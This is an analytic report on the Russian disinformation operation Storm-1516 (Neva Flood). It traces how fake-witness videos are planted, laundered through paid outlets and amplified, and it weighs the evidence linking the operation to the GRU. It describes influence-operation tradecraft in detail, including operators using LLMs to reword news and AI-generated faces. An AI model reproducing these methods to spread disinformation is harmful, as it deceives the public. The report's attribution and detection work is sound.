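# Storm-1516 (Neva Flood) and the evidence that Russian military intelligence runs it

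## What Storm-1516 does and what attribution means

Storm-1516 is a Russian disinformation operation. Its operators invent a scandal, usually about Ukraine or a Western politician who supports Ukraine, film or generate a fake witness to it, and spread the story through fake news sites and social media accounts until people who don't know its origin repeat it. Microsoft coined the name and has since replaced it with Neva Flood, though most people still use the old one. In April 2026 Bloomberg and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body that monitors Russian propaganda, publicly tied the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. How strong the evidence is depends largely on what "tied to" means. Accounts of Storm-1516 often fail to distinguish between paying for a website, trading plans with its owner and deciding everything that appears on it.

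### How a story spreads

VIGINUM, the French state service that detects foreign digital interference, published the fullest account of the method in May 2025. The study appeared under the name of VIGINUM's parent body, the French defence and security secretariat (SGDSN). It covers 77 operations that Storm-1516 ran between August 2023 and early March 2025, where an operation is a false story plus the effort to spread it. The operators have changed some habits since then, but they still mostly plant a story, launder it and then amplify it.

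The operators usually plant a story through a throwaway account. In 45 of the 77 operations, they opened or bought an account on a platform such as YouTube, X or TikTok and posted a video in which a supposed whistleblower or journalist claims to reveal something terrible. They sometimes established the character before releasing the video. "Jules Vincent", a fictitious French freelance journalist, had an X account dating from 2018. The operators began using it to post about ecology, in shaky French, on 15 November 2023. Twelve days later they released a YouTube video under the same name, accusing Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the financier George Soros of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. They began abandoning the account within weeks.

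VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the operations used recruited amateurs, either on camera or for the voice-over. Fact-checkers concluded that one of them, a woman posing as an employee of Cartier in New York, was a student who had lived in St Petersburg. By February 2024 the operators were also generating faces and voices with AI. At least 18 stories first appeared on CopyCop, a large network of fake news sites, and since March 2024 the operators have increasingly used other people's accounts to plant them, probably for a fee.

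An anonymous video is a weak source, so the operators launder it. They write an article based on the video and get an established outlet to publish it, most often in Africa or the Middle East. VIGINUM confirmed this step in at least half of the operations. It can happen quickly. On 29 July 2024 the operators used a throwaway YouTube account to post a false sexual allegation against Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, set during a trip to Nigeria. A Nigerian site, Daily Post, ran an article on it the next day, and from 31 July other accounts spread the story with details from the Nigerian version. The outlets seem to do this for money. At least seven of the articles carried a label such as "sponsored", and The South African, a news site, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish one story.

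Most readers encounter the story through amplification. CopyCop sites republish it, sometimes more than a hundred at once, and a fairly stable circle of pro-Russian commentators shares it in several languages. The operators pay for some of the sharing. The person behind the X account @AlphaFox78 admitted receiving $100 from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian Australian sheltering in Russia's consulate in Sydney, for posting a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the United States.

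After that, the story can spread without its makers, as Russian embassies, state media and occasionally Western politicians pick it up. In November 2023 the operators claimed that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. JD Vance, then a senator and now US vice president, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed more support for Ukraine. Bloomberg's journalists revisited the episode in the investigation behind Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). VIGINUM judges that most of this later sharing is opportunistic or unwitting. This matters for attribution because an embassy's repost is not evidence that the Russian state ordered the story.

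The biggest recent change is in the fake sites. Until mid-2025 they mostly posed as local papers that did not exist. Since then the operators have repeatedly cloned real brands, which lets them plant and launder a story in one move. In November 2025 they built PageSix.now, an imitation of the New York Post's gossip pages, to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's old townhouse. They were still cloning news sites in the summer of 2026, when they spread four false stories about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the subject of DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). (DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, dates the start of the whole operation to August 2024. This looks like a slip for August 2023, since DFRLab also has researchers monitoring it from the end of 2023.)

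### How much of it there is

The most quoted figures come from NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims in the news. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, analysed its database in December 2025, when the number of false Russian claims about the war in Ukraine had just reached 400. They found that Storm-1516 had created and spread 24 such claims in 2025, while RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's main outlets for foreign audiences, together had 15. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* gives further figures from the same analysis, with 44 claims since August 2023 and 43 million views for the five from November 2025.

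NewsGuard published a newer count, with a different scope, on 27 February 2026. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, found 34 false claims against France and Germany since January 2025, compared with 12 in all of 2024. The 34 claims drew 274 million views on X alone. Claims aimed at the United States fell from 11 in 2024 to one in 2025, the year American aid to Ukraine almost stopped.

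These numbers don't match other counts, mainly because the units differ. VIGINUM had counted 77 operations by March 2025, well above NewsGuard's 44 by December, but NewsGuard's figure covers only claims about the war. Bloomberg's journalists identified more than 190 fabricated stories. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's analysts recorded over 1,000 AI-generated videos in the first three months of 2026, but several videos can serve one story. All the counts point to growth. Views on X don't show whether anybody believed the stories, because a view means only that a post appeared on a screen.

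### Who is supposed to be behind it

The GRU is the intelligence directorate of Russia's armed forces, best known abroad for hacking. The UK government's *Profile* of the service attributes the 2016 theft of Democratic Party documents to its Unit 26165 and the destructive NotPetya malware to its Unit 74455.

In 2018, officers from Unit 29155 tried to murder Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent in Salisbury. The British also link the unit to explosions at Czech ammunition warehouses in 2014. Its newer hacking wing, which the British describe as ill-disciplined, attacked more than 70 Ukrainian government systems in the build-up to the 2022 invasion. In CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, American agencies include influence operations among the unit's activities, so a disinformation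 campaign would be consistent with its other work.

The unit is now part of a larger body, the Department for Special Tasks (SSD). Andrey Averyanov, the unit's founding commander, and his deputy Ivan Kasianenko set up the SSD in 2023, according to *GRU Unit 29155*, a profile by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics. The profile still lists Averyanov as the unit's commander, whereas Ukrainian intelligence names Oleg Kushnir. Many long-serving members followed Averyanov into the SSD's headquarters, so the two accounts may describe different dates.

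The Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE) is a Moscow think tank founded in the early 2000s by the ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. Its stated purpose is to advise private companies on country risk. Its director, Valery Korovin, also helps run a group of websites connected to Dugin's political movement.

John Mark Dougan is a former US Marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016 after an FBI raid. He registers and maintains the CopyCop sites and fills them largely with real news articles that AI tools have reworded. VIGINUM had found 293 of these sites by March 2025. In December 2025 the European Union sanctioned him and Russia gave him a medal. Dougan denies any link to the Russian government, and he told Huet and colleagues, who asked him about the campaign against France and Germany, that he had never heard of "Storm".

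Yuri Khoroshenky, whose name also appears as Khoroshevsky, is the supposed link between Dougan, the CGE and the GRU. Ukrainian intelligence describes him as the GRU officer who coordinates Storm-1516. Much of the argument over the GRU's role depends on what he did and for whom.

### The ladder of claims

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, together with the evidence for it and the degree of confidence in it. For Storm-1516, it helps to split the attribution into six claims, each stronger than the one before.

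1. **The cluster exists.** A cluster is a set of activity that analysts group together because its methods, infrastructure or content match, before they know who runs it. The evidence has to be matches too specific for chance: a shared server, or the same French-speaking man whom VIGINUM spotted in three different operations. A similar style is weaker evidence. Other Russian operations clone news brands as well.

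2. **It is Russian.** Pro-Kremlin content will not do, because sympathisers anywhere can produce it. Analysts need signs that the people or the money are in Russia, or that the operation shares resources with another one already known to be Russian.

3. **Named people work on it.** Here the evidence is site registrations, account records, messages or confessions. Dougan is the clearest case, since VIGINUM could confirm that Storm-1516 uses his sites almost every time. But identifying a worker does not identify the employer, and VIGINUM also wrote that it remained unsure exactly who does what.

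4. **A service pays for it.** This takes two findings: that somebody paid, and that this somebody was acting for the service. A receipt may settle the first and leave the second wide open.

5. **A service directs it.** Direction means giving orders for parts of the operation. The best evidence would be an instruction with a date on it, followed by work that matches. Coordination is a weaker relationship, in which two parties exchange plans and neither has to obey.

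6. **A service controls all of it.** Control means deciding what the whole operation does. Evidence about one branch cannot establish this, however good it is. Somebody would have to show that the service can approve or stop any story, and that no other sponsor can get one made against its wishes.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the less ambitious ones. A service could direct people whom another agency pays, or pay people without directing them. The kind of evidence also changes as the claims become more ambitious, from things like domain registrations, which anyone with the skills can recheck, to things like an intelligence officer's statements to a reporter, which hardly anyone can.

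DFRLab linked the Baltic stories to Storm-1516 through the X accounts that posted them, and added that the cloned sites fit patterns others have attributed to the GRU. The account match is reasonable evidence that the stories belong to the cluster, but it is not evidence that the GRU runs the cluster, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

The most important inference here is from payment to control, and an invented example shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a small film studio makes 40 videos a year. A navy press officer pays for its servers and orders ten of the videos. A shipping company orders another ten and a political party orders five. The owner makes the remaining 15 on his own initiative, guessing at what his clients will like. Then someone hacks the owner's email and publishes the navy's receipts.

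The receipts are genuine and prove that the navy paid for the machines that hold all 40 videos, so in a sense it helped to fund them all. They do not show who chose the subject of any video. If the shipping company deals with the owner's business partner by telephone, the mailbox would contain no record of it, and the navy would look like the only client. A message from the press officer ordering a particular video, sent a week before it came out, would show that the navy directed that video. Evidence of control would be something like the officer vetoing the party's order and the owner complying.

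Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”*, reported that Khoroshenky sent proofs of payment for Dougan's fake sites in 2022 and 2023, starting well before the first known Storm-1516 story. Other Russian operations also publish on those sites. Storm-1516 may also have had at least one other client. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject argues from leaked files that the operation coordinated with the Presidential Administration, the Russian president's executive office. None of this rules out GRU control, but the proofs of payment alone are not enough to establish it.

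### What "high confidence" means

Each claim on the ladder also comes with a degree of certainty, expressed in terms that are easy to misread. *ICD 203*, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules. ODNI last reapproved its analytic standards in June 2023. Analysts must state how likely a judgement is to be true and how confident they are in the basis for it. Confidence depends on the reasoning and on the quantity and quality of the source material. "High confidence" therefore describes how well supported a judgement is, not how likely it is to be true. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, or low confidence in a judgement that something is very likely, because it rests on one untested source.

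Agencies can share a suspicion but differ in how confident they are in it. In 2020 American intelligence assessed that a GRU unit had probably offered Taliban-linked fighters money to attack coalition troops in Afghanistan. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had moderate confidence in this assessment and other agencies had less, according to Grey Dynamics' profile of Unit 29155.

VIGINUM is a French service and does not have to follow an American directive, but it grades its claims in a similar way. Its analysts state with high confidence in the SGDSN report that CopyCop's operators registered a fake site for President Macron's coalition in June 2024 that offered voters €100 each. They could check that claim against hosting records. They used weaker words about the GRU, calling Khoroshenky a "potential" officer of Unit 29155 and Storm-1516 an operation "potentially" coordinated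 by a Russian intelligence service.

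## How the network was found and named

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who direct the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University in South Carolina, were the first to describe the operation, but they didn't name it. In *Infektion's Evolution* (2023), they traced how one improbable story had reached millions of people and found eleven similar stories on the same website. They saw the campaign as an update of a 1980s KGB operation, in which Soviet officers planted a letter in an Indian newspaper to spread the idea that the United States had created the AIDS virus.

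### The Clemson discovery

The improbable story was about Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. In a video, a young woman claimed that she had been an intern at Cartier in New York, and that Zelenska had spent $1.1 million there and then had her fired. The video showed a receipt just long enough for a viewer to take a screenshot.

Linvill and Warren reconstructed the spread day by day. On 30 September 2023 somebody posted the video on a YouTube account that dated from 2020 and had no other posts. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso ran an article about it, and at least four other African sites followed within hours, including The Nation in Nigeria, which placed its version among sponsored content. The next day an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty profiles, began pasting The Nation's article into replies to right-wing influencers. One of them,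 Lord Bebo, shared the story a day later and got nearly 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian outlets carried it on 4 and 5 October, all citing The Nation.

Only one apparently American news site, DC Weekly, ran the story. It claimed to have started as a newspaper more than 20 years earlier, but no such newspaper had existed. Its 17 writers seem to have been invented too, and the photo of its "Senior Political Correspondent" showed a real author with a different name. By mid-November 2023 the site had published over 40,000 articles. For a long time its operators had copied them, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September 2023 they began using AI to reword articles from Fox News. In less than 1% of stories, by Linvill and Warren's estimate, they forgot to delete the model's comments about its instructions. They had evidently asked for a cynical tone, and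 a gentle report on a 9/11 remembrance ceremony came out under a headline about "Hollow Words and Cynical Remembrance".

Technical records linked DC Weekly to Dougan. When the site relaunched in April 2021, it shared an IP address (the numerical address of a server) with his personal website and several of his other projects. It also shared an encryption certificate with his security firm, Falcon Eye Tech, and an early registration record listed the owner as "Mark Dugan". Linvill and Warren note that Kyle Ehmke, a threat researcher, had already pointed out such connections on Twitter.

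Linvill and Warren then looked through DC Weekly's featured articles for other stories that had spread the same way. They ended up with twelve, published between 31 August and 8 December 2023. All twelve had moved from a supposed witness's video on a newly active account to foreign news sites, and from there to DC Weekly and social media. This pattern is specific enough to justify grouping the stories together. But because the search relied on DC Weekly, it could not have found stories that the operators planted without using the site. The number of posts about each story also varied widely. Linvill and Warren counted at least 40,000 English-language posts about Zelensky's supposed yachts, but only about 35 about the claim that the murderer of two Swedish football fans had once fought for Ukraine's Azov unit.

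They were cautious about the sponsor and named no agency. They wrote that DC Weekly had "likely links to the Russian government" and that the wider network was "Russia affiliated". They based this on repeated connections to known Russian propagandists and official Russian sources, and on the woman in the Cartier video, who lived in St Petersburg. They also stressed that the campaign did not work like the old troll farm in St Petersburg, where employees ran fake accounts in bulk. This campaign used few fake accounts, and DC Weekly had no social media presence.

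NewsGuard's staff came across DC Weekly at about the same time, in late November 2023, during a routine scan for Russian disinformation.

### Microsoft's reports during the 2024 election

Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, which tracks foreign influence campaigns, named the network Storm-1516. It was using the name publicly by 17 April 2024, the date of Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). The analysts described the sequence that Linvill and Warren had found, included DC Weekly among the sites, and had seen the stories in English, Russian, French, Arabic and Finnish. They called Storm-1516 a "Russia-affiliated influence actor".

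They also wrote, more broadly, that the most prolific Russian actors were "backed by or affiliated with" the Presidential Administration, and that Russia was relying less on its intelligence services than in 2016. They did not list the actors they meant. The Record's *Russian disinformation efforts around US elections ‘kicked into gear’* (2024) reported the claim differently, saying that a single "most prolific" actor was "housed within" the administration. Neither version of the claim names Storm-1516. If one did, it would be evidence against the GRU, an intelligence service, running the network.

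In late April the operators turned from Ukraine to the American election. They invented a CIA plot to disrupt the vote using a Ukrainian troll farm, and staged a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, published in August 2024, describes Storm-1516 as the most impactful of the three Russian actors targeting the election, but does not name a sponsor for it.

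Microsoft made its boldest statement about sponsorship in September, after Kamala Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) attributed the shift of three Russian operations to attacking Harris to "top-down direction from the top of the Kremlin". Storm-1516 had just released two staged videos against her. In one of them, an actor claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run in 2011, and a San Francisco news site that was only days old spread the claim. Doppelganger, which clones Western news sites, and Storm-1679, which makes fake videos in the style of real news outlets, turned on Harris in the same period.

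Microsoft was claiming that the Kremlin directed themes and messages, not that it directed particular videos or that the GRU gave the direction. Its published evidence was that Russian operations had turned on the Democratic candidate together in the last 90 days of three elections in a row. This timing is fairly weak evidence, because a new candidate gives every propagandist who dislikes the Democrats the same reason to change target in the same month. Microsoft may have had better evidence that it did not publish. It was more specific about other operations in the same report. It described Doppelganger as backed by the Presidential Administration and assessed that Rybar, a large Russian military blog, received some of its resources from there, but it made no such assessment of Storm-1516.

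The last pre-election report, Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), came out on 23 October. By then the operators had filmed a fake park ranger accusing Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft also assessed with moderate confidence that Storm-1516 was behind a video in which a man accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexual assault. The video drew nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours. Microsoft's moderate confidence applies only to the video's link to Storm-1516, not to who runs the network.

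They also described coordination between the makers of Storm-1516's videos and the staff of RT and Sputnik. In their example, an RT correspondent promoted the rhinoceros story and linked to a website from earlier Storm-1516 operations. This is consistent with coordination but doesn't prove it, because a correspondent could do the same without speaking to the people who made the video.

Microsoft called Storm-1516 a "Kremlin-aligned troll farm" in a blog post on the same day, *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024). This seems inconsistent with Linvill and Warren's insistence that the campaign did not depend on trolls. The Clemson researchers had meanwhile found a possible link to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the former troll farm owner. In October 2024, Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Writers of the Storm* that Storm-1516 was "tightly connected"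 to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-described human rights group that began as part of Prigozhin's disinformation network. They thought neither accident nor shared aims could explain how closely the two were linked. Within a year of the discovery, researchers had pointed to the top of the Kremlin and to the remnants of Prigozhin's organisation, but neither team had named the GRU as the sponsor.

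### Recorded Future and CopyCop

Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, gave the network another name, CopyCop, on 9 May 2024. Its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve websites on which the operators used large language models to translate and reword real news.

Recorded Future credits Clemson with identifying the network first, and its own discovery relied partly on Clemson's work. Its analysts found the twelve sites by looking for connections to DC Weekly and the Miami Chronicle, which the New York Times had already linked in March 2024 using Clemson's research. Recorded Future and Clemson both conclude that Dougan ran DC Weekly, but they base this partly on the same evidence.

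The analysts' new contribution was a map of the sites, which they made by tracking a visitor-counting tool hosted at an address belonging to Dougan's firm, Falcon Eye, and encryption certificates that several sites shared. They sorted the sites into groups aimed at the United States, Britain and France, and traced one underlying server to Russia. By March 2024 the sites had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's, and each site appeared to upload articles automatically every hour. On one site, more than 90 articles still contained the operators' instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration".

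Recorded Future judged that the operators were probably in Russia and that CopyCop was "likely aligned with the Russian government", a description that could also fit a volunteer. The New York Times, citing the Clemson researchers and American officials, had gone further and linked the sites to remnants of Prigozhin's troll farm. Recorded Future found no evidence of this link except that the sites promoted the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Dougan told the newspaper that he owned the new domains himself and that they were not part of a Russian influence operation.

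The GRU has a minor role in the May 2024 report. CopyCop's operators republished material from InfoRos, a supposed news agency that Recorded Future considers very likely to be a front for the GRU's Unit 54777. This is thin evidence of a relationship, because the operators also republished material from Fox News.

The operators registered 120 new websites within three days, starting on 10 May 2024, the day after the report came out. The timing suggests they were reacting to the report, although they may have planned the purchase earlier. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) still called the network "likely Russian government-aligned", and found that its AI-written articles got little attention on social media.

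By September 2025, Recorded Future (2025) thought that Dougan very likely ran the sites with support from the CGE and the GRU. Sixteen months earlier, its analysts had described the network only as aligned with Russia. "Support" could mean money, equipment or advice, and it does not imply that the GRU gave orders. The analysts also reported that the operators had probably started running their own language models, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual restrictions, and had begun targeting Moldova and Armenia.

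### Storms, Floods and Blizzards

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. In the system it introduced in April 2023, a family name stands for a country or a type of activity, and another word identifies the group within that family (Microsoft, 2023). Blizzard is the family for Russian state hacking groups, Typhoon for Chinese ones, and Flood for influence operations from any country.

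Microsoft's analysts label a new cluster "Storm" followed by a four-digit number "until we can reach high confidence about the origin or identity of the actor". They then either give it a permanent name or merge it into a group that already has one. Some clusters may keep the Storm label indefinitely.

Knowing a group's country doesn't seem to be enough for Microsoft to give it a permanent name, although the wording of the rule, "origin or identity", would allow it. Microsoft attributes several Storms to China and still calls them Storms. It has treated Storm-1516 as Russian since its April 2024 report, but did not rename it then. Before giving a permanent name, the analysts try to learn about a group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives. They define "full attribution" as knowing the capabilities, techniques, infrastructure, scope and intent of the activity, and neither list includes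 the group's employer.

The difference between Blizzard and Flood matters more for the GRU question. Microsoft defines state hackers as people "acting on behalf of or directed by" a state-aligned programme, so calling a group a Blizzard includes a claim about its relationship to the Russian state. Flood is the label for influence operations, which Microsoft defines only as manipulative campaigns that further the interests of "a group or a nation", so a campaign run by private enthusiasts could qualify.

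Even a Blizzard name does not identify an agency. Forest Blizzard, better known as Fancy Bear, belongs to the GRU, whereas Microsoft connects Star Blizzard to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. A group can get a Flood name whether or not the analysts know which agency is behind it. Microsoft's October 2024 report linked the Chinese operation Taizi Flood to the Ministry of Public Security, while its August report gave the affiliation of Sefid Flood, an Iranian operation, as "Unknown".

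### From Storm-1516 to Neva Flood

Microsoft keeps a public table of the names it gives threat actors. A copy stored on 26 April 2026 lists Neva Flood as "Russia, Influence operations", with Storm-1516 and CopyCop as its other names. Storm-1516 also still has its own row, with the same description but no mention of Neva Flood.

The extra row for Storm-1516 is probably an oversight. The table includes more than a dozen other Storm numbers that Microsoft has replaced with permanent names, and none of those has kept its own row. The row for Ruza Flood, Microsoft's permanent name for Doppelganger, is also incomplete, as it omits the name Doppelganger and the old number, Storm-1099. Microsoft may instead have deliberately kept Storm-1516 for activity it was not ready to include in Neva Flood, but nothing in the table supports this.

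Microsoft does not appear to have announced or explained the new name. The change came after the report of 23 October 2024, which still used Storm-1516, and no later than 26 April 2026. The later date falls in the same month as the public claims of GRU control, but the name could be more than a year older, so there is no good reason to treat it as Microsoft's response to those claims.

Microsoft sometimes explains such decisions. On 31 July 2026 it added a note to its *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025), stating that further analysis had shown Storm-2372 to be part of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state hacking group. Microsoft instead gave Storm-1516 a new name. A similar note merging Storm-1516 into one of the GRU's hacking groups would have strongly supported the GRU attribution.

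By its own rule, Microsoft must have reached high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. It had considered the actor Russian since at least April 2024, so the new confidence probably concerned something else, such as how the operation is organised or how far it extends. Microsoft lists CopyCop among the actor's other names, which suggests that its analysts had come to see the websites and the planted stories as the work of one actor. This inference rests on a single row of a table, but it fits Microsoft's description of its procedure. High confidence that the GRU is responsible would be a separate judgement, and the name does not indicate it. Microsoft names its other Russian Floods after rivers too (the Oka, the Ruza and the Volga), so "Neva" is not a clue to who runs the operation, even though the river runs through St Petersburg, the home of Prigozhin's troll farm.

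The name Neva Flood has not replaced Storm-1516 outside Microsoft. DFRLab still used Storm-1516 in September 2026, and described the operation as "publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence". Microsoft's names cannot serve as evidence for that attribution.

### Websites and planted stories

| Name | Who coined it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Linvill and Warren | December 2023 | Twelve stories with fake witnesses, all published on DC Weekly |
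| Storm-1516 | Microsoft | In public by April 2024 | The actor that plants and launders such stories, on any site |
| CopyCop | Recorded Future | May 2024 | A network of fake news sites, twelve at first and hundreds later, and everything on them |
| Neva Flood | Microsoft | Between October 2024 and April 2026 | The actor behind Storm-1516, with CopyCop as another name |

The name CopyCop first referred to websites, and Storm-1516 to a way of planting stories. The two overlap heavily but are not the same. DC Weekly had been republishing other people's news for more than two years before the first planted story that Linvill and Warren found on it. Most of what the CopyCop sites publish is still reworded news, with no fake witness. The operators of Storm-1516 usually plant a story elsewhere before the sites publish it.

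Some stories fall under both the CopyCop and Storm-1516 names. On 1 April 2024 the London Crier, one of CopyCop's sites, falsely claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. Recorded Future counted the story among CopyCop's "targeted" articles, which are fewer and written by people. An analyst who classified it by method rather than by website would call it a typical Storm-1516 story.

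The distinction has since faded. Microsoft lists CopyCop as another name for Neva Flood, and Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* introduces "CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516". A single name is convenient if one group makes both the websites and the videos, but it can lead readers to mistake evidence about the websites for evidence about the videos. Khoroshenky's proofs of payment for Dougan's websites, for example, do not prove that the GRU paid for the videos.

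## Evidence from websites, videos and accounts

Investigators link Storm-1516 stories mostly through public traces, such as a server's address, a registration date, a face that appears in two videos or the time of a post. These traces are good evidence that the same people made two stories, but much weaker evidence of who employs those people. Some of the traces are also weaker evidence than they seem.

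### How investigators link the stories

Public databases record which websites have used which IP address. In May 2024 the operators posted a fake interview on infosindependants.fr that claimed Paris had renamed a bridge in honour of the Red Army. VIGINUM's analysts found at least eleven other sites connected to Dougan at the same IP address as infosindependants.fr, including the site of his firm Falcon Eye. This is a strong link, because unrelated sites rarely share a server with so many sites connected to one person, including his company's.

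A shared IP address is weaker evidence of a common owner at a commercial host, where one machine can serve hundreds of unrelated customers. The operators now generally use such shared servers, often behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a site's real address. Their fake site for Macron's coalition had an address only a few digits away from that of a fake casino hotel site in Cyprus, which they had built for a story about Zelensky. That alone could mean only that two customers had chosen the same hosting company, but VIGINUM also found one of the operators' fake German newspapers at exactly the same address as the coalition site. Microsoft and Recorded Future had also linked the coalition site to the operators.

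Registration records can help link sites even when the owner gives a false name, because people tend to invent false names in the same way each time or register many domains in one sitting. However, the registrant may be a contractor with several clients. Page design was another clue until the operators began using a different template for almost every site, probably to prevent this comparison. Analysts can still look for AI-reworded versions of the same article across sites. This clue is useful but not decisive, since anyone can feed public articles into an AI model.

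A face or voice that recurs across videos is weak evidence that the same group made them. The French-speaking man in three of the operations appeared twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel, first interviewing passers-by about the bridge and later posing as a reporter investigating Zelensky's French property. But VIGINUM suspects that the operators recruit performers abroad through online services, and an actor who sells short videos can work for unconnected clients. AI has made faces even less reliable as evidence. In the video accusing Tim Walz of sexual assault, the operators seem to have generated the likeness of a real former pupil at Walz's school, so when reporters identified the face, they found a victim of the operation.

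In September 2023 the operators used three YouTube accounts, at most ten days apart, for stories about NATO soldiers, orgies and Islamic State fighters. All three accounts were created on 30 September 2022. VIGINUM concluded that the operators had bought them from the same supplier. This is plausible, but a supplier of old accounts presumably has other customers.

Analysts look closely at who shares a story first. When the same few influencers post dozens of new stories within hours, coincidence is unlikely. But these influencers also promote other material. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* (2026), the Gnida Project, an anonymous volunteer group that publishes as gnidaproject, found that they shared drone videos from "Stalin's Falcons", probably a public relations front that recruits workers for the drone maker Alabuga. A marketing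 agency had told a journalist that its client wanted to reach English speakers. An analyst who relied only on the first accounts to share something could mistake a recruitment advertisement for a Storm-1516 story.

Linvill and Warren grouped the first stories by the sequence of steps through which they spread. This sequence is harder to dismiss as coincidence, because few campaigns would combine the same steps by accident. But others can copy it, and parts of it are older than Storm-1516. Prigozhin's organisation was paying African news sites to publish its stories before Storm-1516 began.

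A story that matches on several of these points is much more likely to belong to the cluster. But the points may not be independent evidence of who sponsors it. If a single contractor rents the servers, buys the accounts and pays the influencers, all the traces lead to that contractor.

### VIGINUM's study of 77 operations

VIGINUM combined all these methods in its May 2025 study. The earliest of the 77 operations in the study dates from 20 August 2023, when a fake Egyptian journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in Egypt for $5 million. Thirty-five operations targeted Ukraine and its leaders, and 14 stories accused Zelensky or his circle of spending stolen aid on luxuries. The other 42 targeted Western politicians and governments or the Russian opposition. At least 20 concerned elections, 12 of them in the 2024 American campaign.

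The analysts found at least seven methods of amplification. Besides using the CopyCop sites and paid influencers, the operators planted comments under articles on sites such as the Daily Mail, Breitbart and Fox News. NewsGuard had traced these comments to at least 194 fake users. A few days after a story first appeared, a small group of Telegram channels brought it to Russian readers. The first to post was usually @golosmordora. VIGINUM therefore believes the operation also supplies domestic propaganda.

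On the question of who is involved, VIGINUM graded its claims in the headings of the study. Dougan's involvement is "avérée", or proven. The circles around Prigozhin and Dugin show "proximité", closeness. A Russian intelligence service coordinates the operation only "potentiellement". (VIGINUM also dates Microsoft's change of name to Neva Flood to March 2025, a few months after the Washington Post had publicly linked the operation to the GRU.)

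The case against Dougan relies on the history of his sites. CopyCop grew out of websites that he openly claimed, such as badvolf.com, which he registered in April 2017 to sell computer equipment. Two later sites on the same small set of servers, DC Weekly and Clear Story News, helped spread the first Storm-1516 stories. At least three stories also appeared on his personal Telegram channel. VIGINUM is sure that he maintains the sites, but wrote only that he "could" also help make the stories.

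### The connection to Prigozhin's organisation

Prigozhin founded Project Lakhta, the parent of his troll farm, in 2013. VIGINUM's best evidence that Lakhta's staff worked with Storm-1516 comes from two stories. On 20 October 2023 somebody registered azov-france.fr, a fake recruitment site for Ukraine's Azov unit. VIGINUM attributes the site to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days later Storm-1516's operators released a video of a supposed Algerian recruit to Azov, apparently mainly to draw attention to the site. In December they did the same for a fake Ukrainian site promoting gender transition, which Lakhta's staff had registered five days earlier. Lakhta's accounts then helped spread both stories.

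VIGINUM concluded that the two groups could not have done this without coordination. That seems right, because the operators would otherwise have twice had to find an obscure new website and build a video around it within days. Lakhta's X accounts were also the first to post two other Storm-1516 stories, and at least 17 of the foreign outlets that laundered stories for Storm-1516 had previously published material for Lakhta.

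It is less clear that Storm-1516 is Lakhta's successor. In 2024 Microsoft called it an "outgrowth" of the troll farm, possibly run by veterans in St Petersburg. VIGINUM could not confirm all of these links, but its analysts thought that some of Prigozhin's resources had passed to Storm-1516 after his death and the reorganisation that followed. However, the first story on VIGINUM's list dates from three days before Prigozhin died on 23 August 2023. People may have begun to leave Lakhta earlier, after his mutiny in June. They would have needed a new employer, which could have been the GRU, another agency or a private contractor.

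### What VIGINUM found on the CGE and the GRU

The CGE shares an office in central Moscow with several other organisations connected to Dugin. One of them, the Fidel Castro Foundation, had its website on CopyCop's servers, and Dougan has appeared in videos filmed at the office. This evidence leaves little doubt that Dougan and the CGE's staff know each other, but it does not show that the CGE helped to make Storm-1516's stories. VIGINUM could not confirm that the CGE took a direct part. Hock later confirmed from hacked data that the CGE had financed Dougan, which public traces could not show.

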